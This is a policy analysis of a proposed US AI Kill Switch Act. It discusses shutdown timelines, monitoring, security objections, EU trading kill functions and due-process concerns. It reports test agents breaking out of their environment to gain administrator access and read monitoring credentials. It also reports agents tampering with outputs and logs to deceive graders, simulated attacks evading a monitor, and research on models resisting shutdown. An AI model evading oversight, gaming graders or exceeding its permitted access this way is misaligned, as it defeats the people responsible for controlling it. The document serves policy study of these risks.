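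This gap will matter more as open-weight models improve. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the models in the breach. At the time of Lieu's interview, officials and AI companies were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The bill would give the government no way to recall such a model after an incident. But this lack of outside control also made an open-weight model useful to Hugging Face in July, when hosted models refused to help its staff analyse the attack.

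If a model did escape to computers that nobody could identify, the remaining options would be poor. Vermeer, also of RAND, assessed several of them in 2025, including shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Shutting down the internet would be very difficult, both technically and logistically. The pulse might not work, and it could damage critical infrastructure and risk nuclear escalation. A developer's own switch would be far less disruptive, but it would work only while the developer still controlled every copy.

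### Noticing took longer than stopping

According to OpenAI's technical timeline, the agents first got confidential data out of a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. An alarm for strange behaviour on OpenAI's own network went off eight days and seven hours later, at 12:03 on 19 July. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alarm. The delay before the alarm was about 36 times as long as the delay after it.

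Other cases this year followed the same pattern:

| Case | Time to notice | Time from notice to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 8 days | 5½ hours |
| UK institute's tests | 3 days from the start of testing | About an hour |
| Claude's break-in of January | About 7 months | The test was already over |
| Anthropic's June withdrawal | None: a letter named the models | 3½ hours |

A working switch would have made little difference in the first and third cases, because each break-in had ended before the company knew about it.

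More sensitive alarms would not have been enough either, because the existing ones twice alerted the people responsible, who misjudged how serious the problem was. When staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, they had already found that agents were using a shared software service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On 5 July another alert led to evidence that someone had taken administrator control of that service, and OpenAI restarted its tests two days later.

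Five and a half hours was a long time, given how fast the agents moved. Between the alarm and the first halt on 19 July, they took control of one of the servers that their test environment ran on, created a new administrator account and read OpenAI's stored secrets, which included credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool.

#### The 15-day deadline

The bill would allow 15 days for a report. In July, little more than half that time passed between the first theft of data and the first halt. OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. A company that learned of a similar attack as it began could therefore report it almost two weeks after it ended without breaking any reporting rule.

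That is fast enough if the reports are meant for learning from failures, but much too slow if the Secretary of Homeland Security relies on them to decide when to issue an emergency order. A victim could alert the Secretary sooner, but in July Hugging Face could not have said which company to stop. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a similar problem in a simulated National Security Council meeting, where officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need.

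Congress could keep the 15-day deadline for a full report but require a short first notice much earlier. That notice would only need to cover which model was involved, whether it was still running and whom to call.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it monitors its models and when it stops them. It already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not used them in the tests that led to the breach. It now requires them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For its newer Astra models, it extended the requirement to all inference with tools.

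The system uses simple detectors to check the model's internal activity at every step. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the inference it covers.

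If that rule had applied to the 19 July alarm, staff would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule might have mattered more on 27 June. If the system had put that day's alert in its most serious category, staff would have needed proof that it was a false alarm to continue.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. A warning that early could have prevented the break-in, but it might not have protected the Modal customer whose application the agents took over on 9 July, about 44 hours before they first got data from Hugging Face.

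The estimated result is also easier to achieve in hindsight. OpenAI improved the monitor it used in its investigation specifically to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the breach. If the deployed system benefited from the same work, the estimate is a better guide to a repeat of the July breach than to a new kind of failure.

Anthropic's test results are a reason for caution about monitors in general. In a report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, the company described testing its monitor with 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks evaded the monitor in all ten trials, and it caught only eight every time, Axios reports. METR, the evaluation group, then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Because the 40 simulated attacks were designed to test the monitor, the figures do not show how much ordinary misbehaviour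 it would miss.

It is also risky to assume that a model will cooperate. Gruetzemacher cites 2025 research in which AI systems resisted shutdown in tests. OpenAI found that the models in the breach sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to deceive the automated graders, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

#### Stopping without a person

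OpenAI ultimately aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It is working on a system that would end a test if the staff it pages do not answer quickly. It is also building a tool that would let responders stop all work of one type, or all agents of one type, across the company.

Gruetzemacher supports automatic stops for accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow. He compares them to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, which are set up in advance, take effect without a meeting, and can be reset quickly. For an AI system that deliberately works against human control, he recommends planned measures that officials escalate step by step, because the system would adapt to each one. The Hugging Face breach falls somewhere between the two cases. The agents evaded controls on purpose, but they did so to get a better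 score, and the breach was far smaller than the catastrophes his framework addresses.

Automatic stops will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI warns its customers that its monitoring can flag legitimate activity. A false alarm during an internal test wastes research time, while one that shuts off a model for every customer could interrupt thousands of businesses. It therefore makes sense to automate stops for tests and single sessions first, and to keep a person in charge of a worldwide shutdown for now.

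Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that industry safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained significant control over resources before anyone detected it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control will probably emerge gradually, leaving time to act on early signs. The two months of signs before the Hugging Face breach fit that description, although the final stage took only days.

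OpenAI's new rules deal with this problem more directly than the draft bill, which sets no standard for how closely a company must watch its models. But OpenAI adopted its rules voluntarily and could relax them.

### What users lose and how a backup helps

A shutdown that works technically can still harm the people who depend on the model. The damage in June was small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and most large companies had not yet built it into anything important, according to *Total Recall*, an analysis by the technology advisory firm Forrester. Forrester warns that customers may have had more time to build a model into their work before the next suspension. A supplier might also be legally unable to give them notice.

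TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also warns that an AI system suddenly going offline on government orders could interrupt a business that has no other model ready. The notice the draft bill requires might reach users only after the model had stopped.

The easiest backup is another model from the same company. When Fable 5 disappeared from Copilot, GitHub told customers that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were still available. Anthropic was already routinely switching models. For example, when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request about hacking or biology, Opus 4.8 answered instead, according to AWS.

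But two models from one developer may share the fault that led to the shutdown. OpenAI presumably stopped models derived from its internal research model partly for this reason, and a customer using one of those as a backup would have lost both. A model from a different company avoids that problem, but it may respond differently to the same instructions, so Forrester advises businesses to test a backup before they need it. They should also list every process that depends on a particular model and ask their software suppliers whether they have backups. For example, a hospital that never bought access to Fable 5 might still use scheduling software that stopped working without it.

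Forrester doesn't think American companies should respond by simply moving to a foreign model, because that model would be subject to another government's controls. It suggests considering foreign suppliers as backups, along with models that a business runs on its own computers. Open-weight models are the obvious choice for running in-house, so some customers who fear shutdowns could move to models that the bill does not reach.

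Good backups would also make a shutdown order more likely when one is needed. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more willing to authorise drastic containment if they expect the resulting harm to be manageable. A Secretary who expected a shutdown to leave hospitals without a vital service might wait for more evidence. This is a reason for CISA to include backups in its rule.

### What a shutdown drill would have to show

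A drill in which staff were told in the morning to shut a model down by the evening would, if they succeeded, repeat what Anthropic did in June. An unannounced drill would be harder. Testers would have an agent do something harmless that looked dangerous, and would record how long the company took to notice, to decide that it was serious and to stop the agent. A weekend would be a good time for this, because OpenAI's alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, the agents reached Hugging Face on a Saturday and the alarm that led to the halt went off on a Sunday.

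The company would then have to stop every copy of the model, including those at cloud partners and any internal versions derived from it. Its own list of copies might be incomplete, as OpenAI's was, so inspectors should compare it with records of which chips were in use during the drill. They should also check that the chips had stopped running the model, since a message confirming a stop command proves only that the system received it. They could use the methods the bill provides for checking a company's response to a real order.

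The drill should also assume that the agents have administrator access and can see what the security team sees, because in July they had credentials for the monitoring tool. It should test whether staff could still stop the agents by using accounts and equipment that the agents could not reach, and whether staff could find what the agents had left behind. Testers might place a harmless program on a machine at another company that had agreed to take part, then see whether the developer traced it and told the owner. A few customers could switch to their backup models at the same time and report what stopped working.

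Finally, the company would have to decide when to turn the model back on. It should be able to explain what went wrong, show that it has removed the cause and name the person who approved the restart. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after repairing the damaged service, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

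## The objection that a required shutdown mechanism is a security weakness

A shutdown mechanism that works for a company's staff would also work for anyone who stole their access. Luke O'Grady bases his case against the bill on this risk in a commentary CyberScoop published on 31 August 2026. He calls the required switch a backdoor, meaning a vulnerability that engineers create on purpose. He argues that attackers will look for it, that defenders will usually fail to protect it, and that a public law would make the weakness widely known.

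O'Grady expects AI agents to become part of banking, online shopping, power grids and water systems. If so, he says, the bill would in effect build kill switches into infrastructure that the whole US economy needs. A month earlier, Derek E. Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, and Thinh H. Nguyen made a similar case in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They think the switch would not stop a rogue AI and would create new dangers for infrastructure.

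Security experts have made this kind of argument for more than thirty years. The National Law Review summarises it as the claim that changing a system's safety design for one powerful user creates vulnerabilities for all users, and traces it from the 1990s to this year's dispute between Anthropic and the government.

### The Clipper Chip

O'Grady's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US electronic spying and codebreaking agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), developed in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let the government listen in. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) describes how it worked and is by Matt Blaze, who found the chip's best-known flaw while he was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories.

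For each call, two Clipper phones agreed on a session key, a secret number for scrambling the conversation. A chip would not decrypt anything until it received a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the sending chip's serial number and a copy of the session key encrypted with a second key unique to that chip. The government kept a copy of every chip's unique key, split between two agencies. Police who intercepted a call could read the serial number, get both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the session key and listen.

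A chip couldn't read the locked copy of the session key, so it checked whether a block was genuine by using a checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data. This check was weak because the checksum was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values. Blaze found that a user could try made-up blocks until one passed, which took roughly that many attempts. The two phones would then encrypt the conversation properly, but the block would be useless to the police.

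The flaw let users avoid the backdoor and gave outsiders no way to listen, although O'Grady writes that it let "unauthorized parties exploit that same backdoor". NIST, the government's standards agency, quoted Blaze's draft in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. Blaze wrote that none of his methods would "permit an attacker to discover the contents of encrypted traffic". He also said that one of them added 28 minutes to the start of a call, too long for ordinary telephone use.

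So the chip's access mechanism appeared to work when it didn't. The equivalent danger under the Kill Switch Act would be a switch that reported a successful shutdown while a copy of the model kept running. That is a reason to test the switch, but the draft doesn't require a test before an emergency.

Another of Blaze's criticisms supports O'Grady more strongly. Blaze thought the government's growing database of keys would have attracted eavesdroppers no matter how well the chip worked. The bill would not give the government any keys, but CISA would collect incident reports and might collect details of how each company shuts down its models. A thief couldn't use those files to switch off a model, but could learn from them where to attack. The draft stops the public from requesting the files but does not say how CISA should protect them from hackers.

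Clipper failed for commercial reasons too. It required special hardware when software could increasingly do the same job at almost no cost. AT&T sold the only full product that used it, a telephone device costing more than $1,000. An AI company's shutdown controls are mostly software that it already needs, so Clipper's commercial problems are a poor guide to the bill.

#### Secrecy and availability

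O'Grady concedes that the Clipper Chip endangered confidentiality, by giving outsiders a way to read private messages, while a shutdown switch endangers availability, because someone could use it to take a service offline. He still considers both the same mistake, since in each case Congress would create one security problem to solve another.

The difference matters more than he allows. Nobody can make a stolen conversation secret again, and the victims may never find out about the theft. When a model stops answering, though, customers notice within minutes, and the company still has the weights and can turn it back on. But even a short outage could be dangerous in a hospital or a power company's control room. An attacker might also time an outage carefully, for example by shutting off the AI system a security team was using to investigate another attack.

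The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a US law passed in 1994, is a closer parallel than the chip. It requires telephone companies to build their networks so that the authorities can intercept calls. As under the bill, the companies control the capability and use it when the government lawfully orders them to. The Daily Economy's *SaltTyphoon Hackers Exploit ‘Backdoor’ Installed by Congress* blames that law for the hacking group Salt Typhoon's intrusion into the networks of AT&T and Verizon. Company control therefore does not make a shutdown switch safe.

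However, spies value a wiretapping system because it works without anyone noticing, whereas a shutdown is obvious. As a safeguard, the 1994 law also requires lawful authorisation and the active involvement of one of the carrier's employees before an interception can begin inside the carrier's premises. The Kill Switch Act draft has no rule about who inside an AI company may operate the switch.

### What would be new

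The draft on the U.S. House of Representatives website gives the government no remote access to any model. The company would control the shutdown mechanism, and its employees would carry out orders from the Secretary of Homeland Security, so "backdoor" is a misleading name for the arrangement. The closest the draft comes to a government connection is a clause that lets CISA use telemetry to check compliance. If CISA asked for a live data feed, attackers could target it, although the feed would not need to carry commands.

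Companies already have the weakness that O'Grady describes. In June, Anthropic's response to the Commerce Department became what *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) calls "a de facto global shutdown", although no law had required Anthropic to build a switch. Any company that runs a hosted model has to be able to replace a faulty version or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. An attacker can target those controls today, and voting down the bill would not remove them.

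O'Grady says the bill repeats the approach of the Chip Security Act, a separate proposal meant to stop smugglers from getting advanced AI chips to China. His CyberScoop article says that proposal requires a kill switch in the chips. His earlier article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says only that chips would have to verify their location and that officials would study whether to add other mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* defends the proposal and says its text explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also says the draft avoids suggesting mandatory kill switches. A switch inside a chip would be a bigger change than one for a hosted model, because it could give an outsider control over hardware that a customer owns, while a hosted model is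 already under its developer's control.

The Kill Switch Act would still add some risk, partly through the duty to keep the shutdown capability working. If CISA's rule required every company to build the same system, a single flaw could expose all the largest developers. CISA could avoid this by specifying what a shutdown must achieve and leaving the design to each company. It would also have to be careful about what it includes in its voluntary standards, because the draft requires it to publish them on a public website.

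Another risk is complacency. Axios reports that President Trump said we "always have something to stop them". People who believe that may spend less on monitoring and backups, and a law called the AI Kill Switch Act could strengthen the belief without making it true. O'Grady's worry that the law would alert attackers is less convincing, because the June shutdown was already public.

#### Forged orders

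A criminal could abuse the official channel for emergency orders without breaking into an AI company, perhaps just by forging a convincing order. The company would have little time to question it, because disobeying a real order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours.

The draft does not specify how the Secretary must deliver an order or how a company can check that it is real. A forger could order a full shutdown, or could falsely report a hospital's account as a risk and ask the company to suspend it. CISA could prevent most of this with little effort by exchanging contact details and digital signature keys with each company in advance. Company staff could then take a few minutes to verify the signature and call a known number before acting.

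An attacker might also try to provoke a genuine shutdown order. Someone could trick a model into disabling its own monitoring, then report the result to CISA. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate to the incident, which offers some protection, but investigators would need time to work out that a person had caused the incident deliberately.

#### Who can press it, and who can break it

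Protecting the switch makes it slower to use. If one employee can stop a model worldwide, so can a thief with that employee's password. Requiring two people makes this harder but could delay a shutdown in the middle of the night. A company could let one person stop a single agent or test but require two for a worldwide shutdown.

O'Grady focuses on attackers who would use the switch, but an attacker could also disable it. At the start of their Washington Examiner article, Bambauer and Nguyen imagine a version of this in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and is attacking the electricity grid. It has also changed the passwords on its own servers, so its human controllers can't get in.

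A switch that depended on those passwords would fail, but one that used separate accounts or let staff physically disconnect the servers might still work. The scenario is less far-fetched than the air traffic control part makes it sound, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's research systems in July. It is a good argument for requiring companies to keep the switch out of a model's reach, and the draft has no such requirement.

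### Power grids, water systems and backups

The draft lists backup systems and the risk of a shutdown measure disrupting critical infrastructure only as things for the Secretary to consider when writing the shutdown rule, and its emergency provisions mention neither. Those provisions require an order to be proportionate to the incident, which accounts for the danger from the model but not the danger from switching it off.

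The bill does not clearly require the Secretary to consider how a shutdown order would affect critical infrastructure. If a serious incident involved a model that a water company used to control its pumps, a sensible Secretary would ask what would happen to the pumps, and a court might expect an answer. Congress could add the risk to critical infrastructure to the factors the Secretary must weigh before issuing an order, with an exception for cases in which waiting would be more dangerous.

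The backup clause also has a practical problem. An AI developer can offer its customers an older model, but it can't redesign a water company's controls or train the staff to run the pumps by hand. Those jobs belong to the water company, which the bill doesn't cover unless it is also a large AI provider. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) therefore advises organisations to have their own plan for a shutdown.

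O'Grady made the same point about chips. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy article, he said a kill switch could endanger lives if the systems that used the chips lacked proper arrangements for shutting down or switching automatically to a backup. A power company without these arrangements would be in trouble after any long outage, whether caused by an attack, a government order or a software fault. The bill might make such an outage slightly more likely, but the company would need the backup anyway.

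### The kill function in European trading

The European Union already requires a kill switch in another industry. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use algorithms to trade to have "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders in any market. This includes orders from the firm's own traders and from its clients.

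ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, allows a trading firm to use a combination of switches and procedures suited to its systems rather than a single switch. But a single decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders or any group of them. ESMA also recommends gradual procedures, because withdrawing a large number of orders at once can disrupt a market.

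The markets where firms trade have a second switch. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (European Commission, 2017), a market can cancel a firm's orders if a technical problem prevents the firm from cancelling them, or after a regulator has suspended the firm. The equivalent for AI would be a cloud company that could stop a developer's model if the developer lost control of its systems.

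The European rules are more detailed than the draft bill:

| Requirement | EU trading rules | Draft Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | The firm must link each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client | None |
| Testing | Yearly stress tests include the kill function | None before an emergency order |
| Staff | Compliance staff must always be able to reach whoever controls the switch, or have access themselves | None |
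| Official action | A market can cancel orders after a regulator suspends a firm | The Secretary can order a company to act |

Tracing would be especially useful for AI, because a shutdown switch is of little use until someone knows which model to shut down. The European Commission explains that a firm can withdraw orders effectively only if it always knows who or what is responsible for them. A similar rule for AI companies would require them to link an agent's actions to the model, the account and the person who started it. OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face attack to its own models until 20 July.

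In the stress tests, firms must run their systems with twice the highest message count and trading volume they handled in the previous six months, without affecting live trading. The tests show whether the controls still work under heavy load, but not whether a thief could misuse them.

#### What the trading rule has achieved

Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* dates the current rule from 3 January 2018, so European trading firms have been required to have a kill switch for almost nine years. There is little evidence of its effects. ESMA calls the function essential for managing risk, especially when an algorithm goes wrong, but it wrote that before the rule took effect. There is no well-known case of an attacker using a trading firm's kill function. That is mildly reassuring, because criminals have strong reasons to attack financial firms, although a victim might not disclose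 such an attack.

An accident in London shows that cancelling an order can prevent large losses but can't undo sales already made. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it before anybody noticed the mistake. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order.

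Trading is an easier case than AI because a trading algorithm does not try to avoid being stopped. Canceling a firm's orders also usually harms mainly the firm and its clients, while stopping a popular model could interrupt thousands of businesses. The trading precedent shows that lawmakers can require a kill switch without giving the government direct control of it, but not how safely an AI company could run one.

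### What the critics would do instead

O'Grady wants Congress to wait for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to finish its security standards for AI agents, and then turn to compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear rules on who pays when an agent causes harm. Bambauer and Nguyen want rules that focus on "rigorous testing, security by design, and resilience", as the University of Florida's news site quotes them. Security by design means building protections in from the start, and resilience means the ability to keep working or recover after a failure.

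Most of these proposals would help. Better security might have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment, and resilience would limit the harm from any outage. Red-teaming is less straightforward, because this year's break-ins happened during tests. If Congress required more testing, it would also need to require secure test environments. O'Grady himself criticises the bill for exempting incidents that happen in tests.

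Liability would give companies a financial reason to prevent harm, but it depends on someone discovering the harm and tracing it to a model. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed until Anthropic told them. A duty to report incidents would therefore make liability more effective. The Kill Switch Act contains such a duty, but the reports would go only to the government.

None of these measures stops a model that is already causing damage. A company that had done all its testing and lost control anyway would still need a switch, and security by design would presumably include one. The critics have a better case against the bill's schedule, which would give CISA only 90 days to write the technical rule. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* warns that developers might find a kill switch hard to implement. Congress could give CISA longer and have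 it use the agent standards once they are ready. It could also amend the bill now to rule out direct government control of the switch and to require companies to protect it from both intruders and their own models.

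## The objection that the bill gives the government too much power

Some commentators on the American right object to the bill because even good security, which can keep thieves and rogue models away from a shutdown switch, can't protect a company from an official who has the legal right to use it. Legal writers who want the government to have an emergency power over AI share this worry, largely because of how the Commerce Department treated Anthropic in June.

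### The charge of a power grab

The conservative site Townhall made the objection most bluntly the day after Lieu introduced the bill, warning in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". Three days later, in the libertarian magazine Reason, Ibrahim's *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI* (2026) objected to the "sweeping power" the bill would give Homeland Security. Ibrahim sees the bill as one more federal attempt to control the industry, after proposals to halt new data centres and moves to take ownership stakes in technology companies.

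The draft would not let the Secretary issue an order "on a whim." Charles's own article lists the events that would allow an order, and a Secretary who merely disliked a company could not cite any of them.

The criticism that the power is "sweeping" is easier to defend, because most kinds of covered incident don't require any harm, and agents misbehave in ordinary work as well as in tests. As companies run more agents, the Secretary may find that every large developer has had a covered incident. The Secretary's discretion would then lie mainly in choosing which company to act against, and the draft gives no guidance on that choice.

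Later administrations would also inherit the bill's emergency power, whichever party wrote it into law. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, raised the same concern about the June order. It expects later administrations to keep the method as a standing tool to use against any company "that becomes inconvenient".

### What the June order showed

Lieu partly agrees with these critics. His office said that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, and he concludes that Congress should write a proper law. A sceptic could reply that an administration willing to stretch one power would stretch the next one too.

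Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis but calls the letter "standardless". The department used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without the public notice and comment that an ordinary rule needs. Harvard Law Review notes that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to all foreign nationals.

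A company has few ways to fight such an order in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, while the controls were still in force, and argued among other things that the models count as informational material.

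#### The quarrel in the background

The government had already cut ties with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon right for kicking Anthropic "out of our building—forever". Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

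None of this proves that the order was revenge. Amazon's researchers had shown officials a flaw in Fable 5, and officials may have acted only because of that flaw. But the letter stated no standard that another company's model could pass or fail, so outsiders could not tell whether the decision was fair or vindictive.

A court finding also gives the suspicion some support. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's earlier blacklisting of Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The finding was not a final ruling and concerned a different decision by a different department, but it makes political misuse of control over AI companies more than a theoretical risk.

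#### Amodei's condition

Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model. Rozenshtein quotes two conditions from the essay. The finding of unacceptable risk should consider a third party's assessment, and the law should include "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

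The bill meets these conditions only in part. Its size and revenue tests apply to every developer, and the Secretary must find that a particular kind of event took place, but no outside body would have to confirm that finding. The draft also does not require the Secretary to treat similar incidents at two companies alike. Proportionality limits how severe an order can be, but a proportionate order could still be unfair if a rival had the same incident and received no order.

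Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, proposed a longer list of protections in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*: a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. The draft bill includes a threshold and a way to contest the decision. It requires the Secretary to explain the finding to Congress but not to the company, and the only independent check is a court case after the order has taken effect.

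Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on relations between the United States and Europe, wanted the administration to say who decides, on what quality of evidence and by what process. The bill answers the questions of who decides and by what process better than the question of evidence. The draft sets no standard of proof, so a finding could rest on a single credible report or on a month of forensic work.

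Three months after the bill's introduction, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The first complaint is unfair to this bill, because the draft names the Secretary. The other two are fair, because the draft doesn't define "shut down" and uses loose terms such as "high-stakes context".

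Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, adds that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. Under the bill, the Secretary could not rely on the word alone and would have to name something the model had done.

### Who checks the Secretary

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether a covered incident had occurred, choose the response, and rule on the company's request to reconsider it, and could fine the company for disobeying. Federal agencies often combine such roles. Courts generally allow this, but they usually expect the agency to hear from the affected party at some point. The draft guarantees a company the opportunity for a hearing before a fine but not before or after a shutdown, even though a hearing matters more for a shutdown.

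Shutting down a very successful product could cost the developer more in lost revenue than the maximum fine. The developer could submit a petition, but the draft gives it no right to meet the decision-maker, see the evidence or question a witness.

Consultation adds less independence than it seems to, because the president appoints and can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security and both officials consulted, the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Those two might bring useful expertise, and one of them might talk a colleague out of a mistake. But the Secretary of Commerce, whose consultation the bill treats as a safeguard, issued the June order that alarmed the critics.

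The remaining check is review by the D.C. Circuit, the bill's most important improvement on June, because the court could strike down an order that lacked evidence or went further than the incident justified. If the government treated two similar companies differently without explaining why, that would also count against it.

The court would be less able to detect a hidden motive, because officials who wanted to punish a company probably wouldn't say so in the agency's written record. Judges rarely let a challenger look beyond that record without strong signs of bad faith. Congress could let the appeals court send a case to a trial judge when a company makes a credible claim of retaliation, so that lawyers could question officials under oath.

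#### An order with no end date

The developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to court, but the order can continue indefinitely. Suppose an order takes effect on 1 March and the developer finishes repairing its model on 10 May. By then both deadlines have passed, and the draft gives the developer no right to show that the danger is gone. The developer could still write to the Secretary and, if the Secretary refused to lift the order, try to challenge the refusal as a new decision, but it would first have to persuade a court to hear the case.

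Federal judges face a much tighter limit in a comparable situation. A temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. A similar rule would suit the bill: an order would lapse after two weeks unless the Secretary renewed it with written reasons, and each renewal would start a new period for challenging it in court. The Secretary could keep renewing the order for as long as a dangerous model needed to stay off.

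The report to Congress has no deadline either. The Secretary could send it months later, after the company had given in and the public had lost interest. Congress could require the report within 48 hours, the same time the company gets to file its petition, and a fuller account later.

#### Changing who the law covers

CISA's yearly update of the definitions could also serve political ends. Very few companies train models this expensive, so a small change to a threshold might cover or exempt a single developer. The Secretary would have to weigh several listed factors but could also consider any others that seemed relevant.

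An agency has to publish and explain a rule, so this kind of favouritism is easier to see in a rule than in a private letter. A company newly covered by a changed definition could challenge it. It would be harder to stop a Secretary from quietly exempting a favoured company, since competitors might struggle to persuade a court that the exemption had harmed them. Congress could reduce both risks by setting the factors in law and requiring CISA to list the companies it expects each change to affect.

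#### Users whom the Secretary names

Much of the debate concerns companies, but the draft also covers users. A developer would need to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identified as likely to break the law or the developer's terms of service. Those terms can be broad, so an official who wanted to silence an advocacy group that used a model for research might be able to find a term the group had broken.

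Even if the bill does not clearly allow the Secretary to order such a suspension, the company might agree to an informal request, because the Secretary's department could investigate it and write the rules that apply to it. The user would have no remedy under the bill, because only the covered company has the right to petition or go to the D.C. Circuit.

The same gap affects businesses that rely on a model. If the developer preferred to settle quietly with the government, its customers could not use the bill's appeal process to contest the shutdown. A short amendment could let a suspended user ask for the reason and seek review.

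### How a food recall works

Lieu answers the charge of excessive power by saying that regulators already take dangerous food, toys and cars off the market. In the case of food, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act quickly and without asking a court.

Until 2011, the FDA could ask a company to recall most kinds of food but could not order it to. The Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law that January, gave the agency that power. The FDA can use it when there is a reasonable probability both that a food is unsafe in one of the ways the law defines, such as contamination or an undeclared allergen, and that the food will cause serious harm to health or death.

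The FDA must then give the company a chance to stop selling the food and recall it voluntarily, and can set a deadline for doing so. If the company refuses or misses the deadline, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the food immediately.

After that order, the agency must offer the company an informal hearing, to be held within two days, where it can argue that the food should stay on sale. If the FDA still thinks a recall is necessary, it amends the order to require one, with a timetable and progress reports. If the grounds for the order are inadequate, the FDA must cancel or change it. Officials below the FDA's commissioner cannot make these decisions.

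The agency has rarely needed to use this power. It issued its first mandatory recall order in April 2018, more than seven years after the law took effect, when a company called Triangle Pharmanaturals would not recall products made from the plant kratom after some of them tested positive for salmonella. Companies usually recall food themselves, partly because they know the agency can order a recall if they don't.

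| | June export-control order | FDA food recall | Draft Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting | Fear of use by foreign military intelligence | Probable serious harm or death | A covered incident has occurred |
| Chance to act voluntarily | Disputed | Required | None required |
| Hearing on the order | None | Within two days | None |
| Duty to lift an unjustified order | None stated | Yes, after the hearing | None stated |
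| Court review | Very limited | Ordinary review of agencies | Direct petition to the D.C. Circuit |

Lieu's analogy holds for the basic principle. An American regulator can force a company to stop selling a product before a judge reviews the case, and few people regard the FDA's authority to do so as overreach.

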